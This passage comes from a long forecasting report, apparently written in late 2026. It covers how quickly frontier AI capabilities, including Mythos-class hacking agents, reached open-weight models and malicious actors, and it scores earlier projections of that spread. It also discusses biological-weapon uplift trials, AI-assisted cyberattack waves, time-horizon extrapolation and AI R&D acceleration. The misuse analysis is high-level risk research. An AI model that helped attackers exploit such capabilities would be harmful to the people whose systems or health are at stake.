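The rise in attacks seems to have been recent. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates over the summer, but as late as 22 September nobody had observed a comparable increase in attacks. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights three weeks before, and Artex had been available for one or two months, so either could have contributed. The attackers' preference for DeepSeek's Flash models suggests that Artex, the free tool, mattered more than GLM-5.3, the strongest free model.

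Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cited the quiet period after GLM-5.3's release to argue that warnings about Mythos Preview had been exaggerated. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Lambert thought that even an accidental release of its weights would have accelerated existing risks rather than causing a sudden jump in them. By 30 October, after a wave of serious flaws and a huge theft of cryptocurrency, he largely stood by this view but admitted that he was nervous and was not a security expert.

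So far the evidence supports Lambert's word, "acceleration". But defenders had months to prepare with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 appeared. They would not have had that time if Anthropic had published the weights in April, so the calm in September is weak evidence of what would have happened then. Two or three months is also a short time to look for harm. Victims of espionage may not find out for years, and a state that has prepared a way into a power grid does no visible damage until it uses that access.

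### How much does AI help with biological weapons?

In biology, the evidence comes from trials with volunteers, not from attacks. In the AISI results described earlier, the odds of a novice writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone. The probability of success rose by a smaller factor. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

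Writing a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent several weeks on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (roughly five).

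With so few successes, the trial could not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. The results on individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered participants slightly or helped them considerably.

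The two results are consistent if practical skill is the bottleneck. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan and a 2% chance of carrying one out. The chance of doing both is 0.2%. If AI raises the first figure to 34% and doesn't change the second, the total more than triples to about 0.7%. That is still small for one person, and it doesn't account for the difficulty of obtaining materials and turning a virus into a weapon. But if thousands of people tried, a small chance for each would matter, and D in the formula above could be enormous for a pandemic virus.

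Neither study provides much evidence about late 2026. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and later models may be better at working out why an experiment failed, which is where novices most need help. Studies of novices also do not measure the benefit to a state programme or a group with a trained biologist. These actors already have the practical skill, so they might be able to use advice that a novice could not. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a High rating for biology in July 2025. The rating triggered stronger safeguards but was not a finding that anyone had used the agent to do harm.

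### Dates for each type of actor

The table gives the earliest date that public evidence supports. GPT-5-class access begins with the paid service. Access without a developer's controls came in April 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K2.6. The column on use covers AI agents of any strength, because no public report links a particular attack to a model at Mythos Preview's level. The FBI lists GLM and Kimi among the models that work with Artex but does not specify which versions.

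| Actor | Access to a GPT-5-class model | Access to a model that builds attacks about as well as Mythos Preview | Use of AI agents in real attacks | New harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | August 2025 | End of August 2026 at the latest | September 2025 | Cyber: less labour per attack; new kinds of harm not shown. Biology: not shown |
| Criminal groups | August 2025 | End of August 2026 | August 2026 at the latest | Cyber: more and faster attacks from autumn 2026; new kinds of harm not shown. Biology: not shown |
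| Individuals and small groups | August 2025 | End of August 2026, on rented hardware | August 2025 at the latest | Cyber: complex attacks by novices possible in 2026, according to the FBI; extent not shown. Biology: not shown |

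## How have earlier projections fared?

The Longterm Wiki's table is right about when US and Chinese labs reached each capability, but its dates for open-weight models and malicious actors' access are too late. Other forecasters' largest errors overestimated how far followers would lag, though some recent forecasts had them catching up too soon.

### The Longterm Wiki's table, cell by cell

In the scores below, "too late" means the event happened before the table's range began. A dangerous agent is one that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview first did on a simulated network in April 2026.

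| Capability | Group | Table's date | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 class | US labs | 2025 | August 2025 | Right |
| GPT-5 class | Chinese labs | 2026 | April 2026 | Right |
| GPT-5 class | Open source | 2027–2028 | April 2026 | Too late by at least 8 months |
| GPT-5 class | Malicious actors | 2028–2030 | Access without a developer's controls in April 2026 | Too late for access by at least 20 months; new kinds of harm not yet decidable |
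| Dangerous agents | US labs | 2025–2026 | April 2026 | Right |
| Dangerous agents | Chinese labs | 2026–2027 | August to October 2026 | Right |
| Dangerous agents | Open source | 2027–2028 | End of August to November 2026 | Too late by at least 2 to 4 months |
| Dangerous agents | Malicious actors | 2028–2029 | Access from the end of August 2026 | Too late for access by at least 16 months; use in attacks not yet decidable |
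| o1/R1 class | Open source | 2025–2026 | January 2025 | Right |
| o1/R1 class | Malicious actors | 2027–2028 | Access from January 2025 | Too late by at least 23 months |

The errors all come from assuming that a capability takes a year or more to get from a Chinese lab to the public. For GPT-5-class models there was no delay, because Kimi K2.6 had open weights.

A stricter threshold would change the scores for dangerous agents. If only OpenAI's Critical level counts, US labs may have reached it in August 2026, no open-weight model is known to have done so, and the projection of 2027–2028 could still be right. The GPT-5 row scores poorly under any threshold.

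### Where the table conflicts with itself

Anyone, including malicious actors, could download R1's weights for free in January 2025. Whoever compiled the table must have known this, yet its o1/R1 row gives open-source models a range that runs to the end of 2026 and malicious actors a date of 2027 or 2028.

The last column might be meant to date effective use rather than access. That would explain only part of the delay, because by autumn 2026 attackers were already running automated campaigns with DeepSeek's small Flash models, which are newer than R1 and probably better at hacking.

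The table also gives 2029 as the latest date for malicious actors to obtain dangerous agents, but 2030 as the latest for GPT-5-class models. Mythos Preview is far more capable than GPT-5, so anyone who has a model like it also has a GPT-5-class model. The GPT-5 range should therefore end no later than 2029. The two ranges are consistent only if a model weaker than GPT-5 can be a dangerous agent with the right software around it, but then dangerous agents should come before GPT-5-class models in every column, which is not what the table shows.

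The delay between open weights and malicious actors is also odd, because it shrinks from two years for R1-class models to one to two years for GPT-5-class models and one year for dangerous agents. Stronger models usually need more hardware and skill to run, which would make the delay grow. Attackers might get quicker at adopting new models, but the table doesn't give that explanation.

### A lag of 18 to 36 months

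A companion model on the Longterm Wiki puts open source 18 to 36 months behind the frontier. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, that would put open-weight GPT-5-class models between February 2027 and August 2028, which matches the table's 2027–2028. The table had the right date for US labs, so its error on open-weight models came from overestimating the lag. The actual lag was about eight months, less than half the low end of the range.

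A lag of nearly 18 months did have a precedent. In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

Epoch AI was describing the past when it reported a one-year lag for open models, but a reader could easily have used that lag as a forecast. The forecast would have put an open model at the level of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2025 and one at GPT-5's level in August 2026. Open models reached those levels in January 2025 and April 2026, about eight and four months earlier.

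Epoch AI later put the average lag of open models at three months, and then at four in Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). These lower figures do not mean that open models suddenly gained nine months, because the three-month average starts in January 2023 and so includes the period when Epoch AI had earlier described them as a year behind.

Much of the difference depends on the date from which the lag is measured. The best models improved slowly for a year after GPT-4, so a model that matched GPT-4 late could still be close to the best. Llama 3.1 405B was 16 months behind GPT-4, but only 71 days behind by Raschka's count.

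Some of the change was real, though. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies a single method to Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On this measure, Epoch AI's estimate of a one-year lag was not far off when it was published, but DeepSeek R1's release made it out of date within three months.

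Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, also from 2024, was further off because it predicted that open-source models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and finds three on track, four unresolved and only the open-source prediction clearly wrong.

### Doubleword's date for zero lag

By mid-2026 it was easy to make the opposite mistake and expect open models to catch up too soon. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted the standing lag of open models on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data put it at zero in six months, on the date in the title of Dborin (2026), *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that date, the lag was still 93 days.

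One new release can change a date projected this way by months. On the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. If the second point is instead GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June, the line reaches zero in about April 2027. Dborin's line used all the data, so it was steadier than either of these. But there is no reason to expect a lag to shrink at a constant rate, since followers have less to copy as they get closer to the leader.

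Dborin did not take the date seriously and explained why in the same post. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was just under five months and had barely changed over time. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two on the coding index, but the gap had grown moderately on most other tests. The gap on the main index had therefore narrowed largely because open models were catching up in programming.

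This warning was more accurate than the headline forecast. The actual lag was closer to Dborin's flat average, about two months away, than to zero, about three months away. On AISI's cyber ranges, which are harder to prepare for than public benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 4.5 months behind.

### How soon would others match Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Less than five months later, GLM-5.3 could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which bears this out. But the prediction gave no date, so it would have been hard to prove wrong, and Anthropic could have claimed success even if this had taken two years.

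On 2 June, Anthropic made a more precise forecast that many other developers would have models in this class within six to twelve months. By 5 December, just over six months later, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot had each matched or nearly matched Mythos Preview, or its close relative Mythos 5, on some hacking tests. The forecast can't yet be judged right or wrong, because Anthropic did not define "many" or specify which skills a model needs to belong to the class. So far, it looks more likely to have overestimated the time needed than to have underestimated it.

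Also in June, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, estimated that open models in Mythos Preview's class were four to eight months away, meaning October 2026 to February 2027. GLM-5.3 reached that class in building attacks a month or so before this range, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached it in attacking whole networks within the range, when its weights came out in November. Of the forecasts here with a definite date, Mollick's is among the most accurate, though he was looking less than a year ahead and could see how the previous generation had spread.

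scaling01's projection for Chinese models, which works out at about January to June 2027, is still open.

### Lambert's review of the predicted harm

Forecasts of what would happen once others had such a model are much harder to score. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" with an open-weight Mythos in April. He wrote that opponents of open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure and do unprecedented harm, and that these opponents were set up to be wrong.

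A run of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab, followed in what people called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert reviewed his argument and what the other side had said. He still thought some of the warnings were exaggerated, including Anthropic's claim that the fallout could be severe. He was kinder to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had predicted that Mythos would cause chaos by giving attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software. Lambert thought there had been some chaos, but only at companies running large digital products.

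He mainly regretted using the word "fine". He had meant that the software industry would go through an expensive and difficult change in how it works, which he distinguished from public infrastructure actually going down. He conceded that "fine" understates the change for anyone who wasn't expecting disruption.

In that narrower sense, Lambert's view still held in early December, since no public evidence linked an infrastructure collapse to an open model. But this does not refute his opponents, because criminals never got Mythos Preview in April and neither side had said how much damage would settle the argument. The evidence also changed within weeks of Lambert's first verdict, which shows the danger of judging harm too early.

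### AI 2027 on China

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, was their best guess at how AI would develop. It follows a fictional leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power.

Both numbers were close. The main Chinese models of April to June 2026 were five to eight months behind on broad tests, and the Federal Reserve analysis put China's share of high-end computing at about 14%. The match on the lag is a little less exact because the scenario counts models that OpenBrain has not released, and the real lag would have been longer if measured against unreleased American models.

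Dean's supplement on security made a separate forecast of hacking skill, using the Cybench benchmark and a "hacking horizon". The hacking horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a team of five top professionals.

| | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, Cybench | 40% | 80% | 100% |
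| DeepCent, Cybench | 35% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenBrain, hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
| DeepCent, hacking horizon | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 hours |

These figures imply a lag in months if we assume that OpenBrain's horizon grows at a steady percentage rate within each year. It would then pass 12 minutes in January 2025 and two hours in June 2026, which would put DeepCent almost 11 months behind in December 2025 and six months behind a year later. AISI put open-weight models six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in July 2026, so Dean was right that the lag would shrink, but it shrank slightly faster than projected.

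Dean's forecasts of Cybench scores for December 2025 were also close to the results CAISI measured, which were 73.5% for GPT-5 and 40% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The comparison is rough because Dean allowed ten attempts per challenge and was forecasting scores for unreleased models.

*AI 2027* was less accurate about other followers. It placed OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the forecasters' own review from early 2026, puts the lead among top US companies at zero to two months. In the scenario, an open-weight model matches OpenBrain's late-2025 public model in early 2026. That timing is right if the fictional model corresponds to GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 passed in April, but a couple of months too early if it corresponds to GPT-5.2, which GLM-5.2 matched in June.

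Its boldest forecast about China, the theft of OpenBrain's most advanced model in early 2027, is not yet decidable.

The same review found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, with each category of prediction weighted equally. The average across the 15 individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the predictions concern computing power, so the reviewers preferred the 65% figure.

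The forecasters moved their expected dates later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved them earlier again because programming agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their estimate of China's lag has proved more accurate than their dates for the frontier.

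### Did a Chinese lab take the lead?

The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions each year for the following year and then grades them. In 2024 it predicted that an open alternative would surpass o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 did so in January 2025, though barely, scoring 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on one mathematics test and 49.2% to 48.9% on a programming test. The forecast was still much closer to events than a prediction of a one-year lag would have been.

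Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) predicted that a Chinese lab would top a global leaderboard. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this as a hit because Kimi K3 reached first place in July 2026 on the web development leaderboard run by Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The entry notes that Kimi K3 led on one kind of task, not overall.

Before that result, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, also from State of AI Report, had set a stricter test. It required broad capability and a lead that survived routine updates, and said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". The prediction failed this test because Kimi K3 won on a subtask, while American models still led broad indexes in December.

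Regrading one prediction hardly changes the publisher's long-run record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, but it matters more for the 2025 batch, which had only two hits out of ten. It also shows how much discretion a vague phrase like "a major leaderboard" gives the grader.

### How fast did the frontier move?

Projections of when each actor will reach a capability also depend on when that capability first arrives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with events in October 2026. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended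 to take six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, from METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
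| Solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were above average, so most people missed by more. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he had hedged between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, as does a rise from 10% to 20%. If the odds double five times, a score of 2% becomes about 40%, whereas adding two points each time would give 12%.

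This second mistake could affect forecasts for any group of developers. A follower that scores 4% when the leader scores 30% may be only a few doublings behind, even though the gap looks much larger.

Some forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but the median forecasts in a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were close on most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, where the median was about 20 points too low. This miss is more relevant here than the successes because hacking is the skill that matters most to the Longterm Wiki's row on dangerous agents.

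Forecasts of AI's effects on society also did better than forecasts of its skills. Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and there wasn't one. There is a similar gap in the area Lambert covers, where skills have spread faster than expected but the harm has so far fallen short of the strongest warnings.

### Which errors recur?

The forecasts other than the Longterm Wiki's compare as follows:

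| Forecast | Made | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: open-source models fade | 2024 | Wrong |
| State of AI Report: an open model beats o1 on several benchmarks | 2024 | Right, by small margins |
| Epoch AI's one-year lag, if used as a forecast | November 2024 | Four to eight months too late |
| *AI 2027*: China about six months behind in mid-2026 | April 2025 | Right |
| *AI 2027*: US rivals three to nine months apart | April 2025 | Lag too long |
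| *AI 2027*: an open model matches the late-2025 public frontier in early 2026 | April 2025 | Right or slightly too early |
| Air Street Press: a Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard | 2025 | Right for one task, wrong for general capability |
| Dborin's line: no lag on 3 December 2026 | June 2026 | Too early |
| Mollick: open Mythos-class models in four to eight months | June 2026 | Right or slightly too late |
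| Anthropic: many developers reach Mythos Preview's class in six to twelve months | June 2026 | Not yet decidable |

The most serious mistake was treating open weights as a distant last stage of technical progress. This caused the Longterm Wiki's errors, which range from months to years, and the clearest miss in *Situational Awareness*.

Forecasts that underestimated the lag were off by less and mostly came later. After DeepSeek-R1, some forecasters extrapolated from the recent rapid catch-up and predicted parity. Both groups of forecasters seem to have given too much weight to the latest surprise, though the Longterm Wiki's table is an exception, since it came after R1 and still assumed long lags.

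These forecasts are too few to establish a general bias. Four clearly overestimated how far behind followers would be: the Longterm Wiki's forecast, *Situational Awareness*, Epoch AI's lag figure and *AI 2027* on American rivals. Dborin's line and the forecast of a Chinese leaderboard lead underestimated the gap. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least four out of six would still overestimate the gap about 34% of the time.

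Even that calculation is generous, because the forecasts are not independent. DeepSeek-R1 alone made Epoch AI's estimate of the lag obsolete, helped to refute *Situational Awareness* and made the State of AI Report's prediction come true. If DeepSeek had kept R1's weights private, as Alibaba later did with Qwen4-Max, several forecasts would have scored differently. The sample also favors memorable forecasts. Dborin's is well known because it named an exact day, while dull predictions that came roughly true are less likely to be reviewed.

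Todd's evidence that people underestimated progress at the frontier is stronger, since it includes surveys with many participants and questions set in advance. But those questions overlap heavily, so a single burst of progress in mathematics and programming would outpace the forecasts on most of them.

Forecasters were also overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about AI in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that at most half of them could be right.

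The scoring date also biases the results toward "too late". In December 2026, a forecast for 2028 can already be proved too late, but not yet right or too early. Four of the eight cells in the Longterm Wiki's two forward-looking rows have ranges that begin in 2027 or later, so they could only be scored "too late" or "not yet decidable". Those four misses are real, but there will always be more forecasts that were too slow in a count taken now than in one taken in 2030.

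## How wide should the uncertainty be for dates up to 2030?

If no model has a capability yet, a forecast of when open-weight models will have it should usually span two to three years. Most of that uncertainty is about when a leading lab will get there, because followers have recently been only months behind. Once a lab has the capability, the forecast for open-weight models can narrow to well under a year.

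US labs have already passed both thresholds in the Longterm Wiki's table, so forecasts up to 2030 need harder thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity is one candidate, since OpenAI has not confirmed that any model has reached it. Another candidate is an AI that can replace a company's human researchers.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

Forecasters of first arrival often start from METR's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed as a way to express AI skill in human terms. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

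wait = d × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

where d is the doubling time. Going from 16 hours to 64 hours takes two doublings, for example, or eight months if d is four months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months, compared with 165 days on the older set of tasks. In their April 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo used four months and his co-author Eli Lifland used 4.5, down from 5.5 the quarter before. The table applies these three rates to the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026.

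| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month (167 hours) | Horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | August 2028 |
| 4.5 months | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 5.5 months | October 2027 | June 2029 |

The choice of doubling time matters more for more distant targets, moving the date by five months for a horizon of one working month and by ten months for a horizon of one working year. All the dates would be earlier if Mythos Preview's true horizon was longer than 16 hours.

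Choosing the time horizon an AI must reach is harder than choosing how fast horizons will double. Kokotajlo used to think an AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years before a company would rather keep it than all its human software engineers. He cut this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. With a four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does.

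They also point out that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will curve upwards. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, a horizon of one working year would arrive around the start of 2028, seven months earlier than with steady doubling. METR found that steady doubling fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, in which doublings get faster and faster. It has seen no sign of a slowdown either. But the fit is to horizons of minutes and hours, so it is limited evidence about horizons of months.

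### How reliable is the trend?

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would shift a forecast seven doublings ahead by under three months. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to nearly five months of progress. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the analysis could not test.

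Doubling the time horizon is harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside this range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters should give more weight to models with horizons already above 30 minutes, because progress through the easier range could make the trend look faster than it is.

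Doubts about how well the tasks represent real work are more serious. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially at some skills but were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at programming, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

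*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% reliability, the trend implied that models could complete tasks 33 times as long as they managed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. Each gap equals just over five doublings, a delay of about 20 months at four months per doubling. The delay would be longer if horizons grow more slowly on real work, as Naam says they did at OpenAI between June and October.

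Some of this difference may come from how each side counts hours. METR times people who are new to a task, and a company's own staff would probably do the same work faster. Naam's comparison matters more for some thresholds than for others. Choosing a research direction depends on judgment, so benchmark trends could make automated research look much closer than it is. Hacking is more like METR's tasks because a computer can usually check whether an attack worked, although real networks have defenders, which most tests lack.

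### Is progress speeding up?

Extrapolating a steady trend gives the wrong date if AI has begun to speed up its own development. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined this possibility using internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times.

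The estimate relies on an internal index that combines many test results. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on this index and then gained about 29, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about test difficulty gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, so the speed-up could be slight.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this so that confidential information wouldn't help other developers.

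The acceleration may also have been a single step. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same a year later because it was late to apply reinforcement learning on a large scale. On this view, the frontier as a whole sped up only once, and AI's help with research explains little of the acceleration. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration on three of four measures of capability, where progress became two to three times as fast. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

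A one-time speedup and a continuing acceleration give similar dates for thresholds expected around 2027, but very different dates for those expected around 2030. A threshold two years away at the old pace is one year away at double the pace, and between eight and 18 months away over METR's plausible range. If the pace keeps rising, even eight months could be too long. Applying these multiples to the time-horizon dates above could count some of the acceleration twice, because the recent doubling time may already include it.

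### What the pretraining data show

Two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published figures that appeared to show a much larger acceleration. They concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. The usual measure is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better prediction lowers the loss, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

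*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 of these models, which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the data put the multiple between four and ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

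A sudden fall in pretraining loss does not establish that first arrival is coming seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was nevertheless far more capable, so progress can be fast even when the loss barely changes.

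The broader measures support this caution. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning. Gains in that skill could have raised benchmark scores while pretraining stalled, and could have slowed once pretraining began to improve quickly.

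The break may also reflect a temporary catch-up by OpenAI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes it to two years in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026, OpenAI released a model that combined the research it had accumulated, and larger training runs followed. If so, the loss will fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up that backlog of research. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling before then. This fits gw's explanation, though the two companies used different test data.

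Measurement problems could also exaggerate the break. OpenAI's test sample is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company switched to a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If the new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the loss would appear to have fallen less before 2026 than it really did, making the later fall look steeper by comparison.

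### Evidence for a steady pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although the Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

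The company's position was less clear a month later. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building newer AI a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International published on 29 November. He may have meant that AI helps a great deal but doesn't yet change the overall pace. Writing code is only part of the work, and the lab still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

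The evidence therefore supports a faster pace at Anthropic, probably with some help from AI, but it doesn't show that every lab now accelerates each year. The pretraining data are a reason to give more probability to very early dates, but the middle of the forecast should move less.

### A forecast that moved in three months

Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, drew a stronger conclusion in August 2026, giving a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This means a system so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

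METR's assessment was the largest influence. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, roughly what follows from attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then used several methods to estimate the new date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
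|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs with the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

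These dates span almost a year and a half, but the true uncertainty is wider. Several of the methods rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's data, so one mistake could move several dates together. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speed-up, the model run that gives February 2027 starts from the wrong premise.

A consistent forecaster's expected date should not move by more, on average, than the uncertainty already in the forecast. If new evidence typically moves the date by 12 months, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) should be at least 12 months. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer moved about 18 months in one quarter at the start of 2026. One large move could be chance, but it suggests that 12 months is a modest standard deviation for a threshold several years away.

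### Adding the lag

Suppose, then, that first arrival has a standard deviation of 12 months, and that the lag for open weights has one of three months. If the two are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the follower's date is

√(12² + 3²) = √153 ≈ 12.4 months

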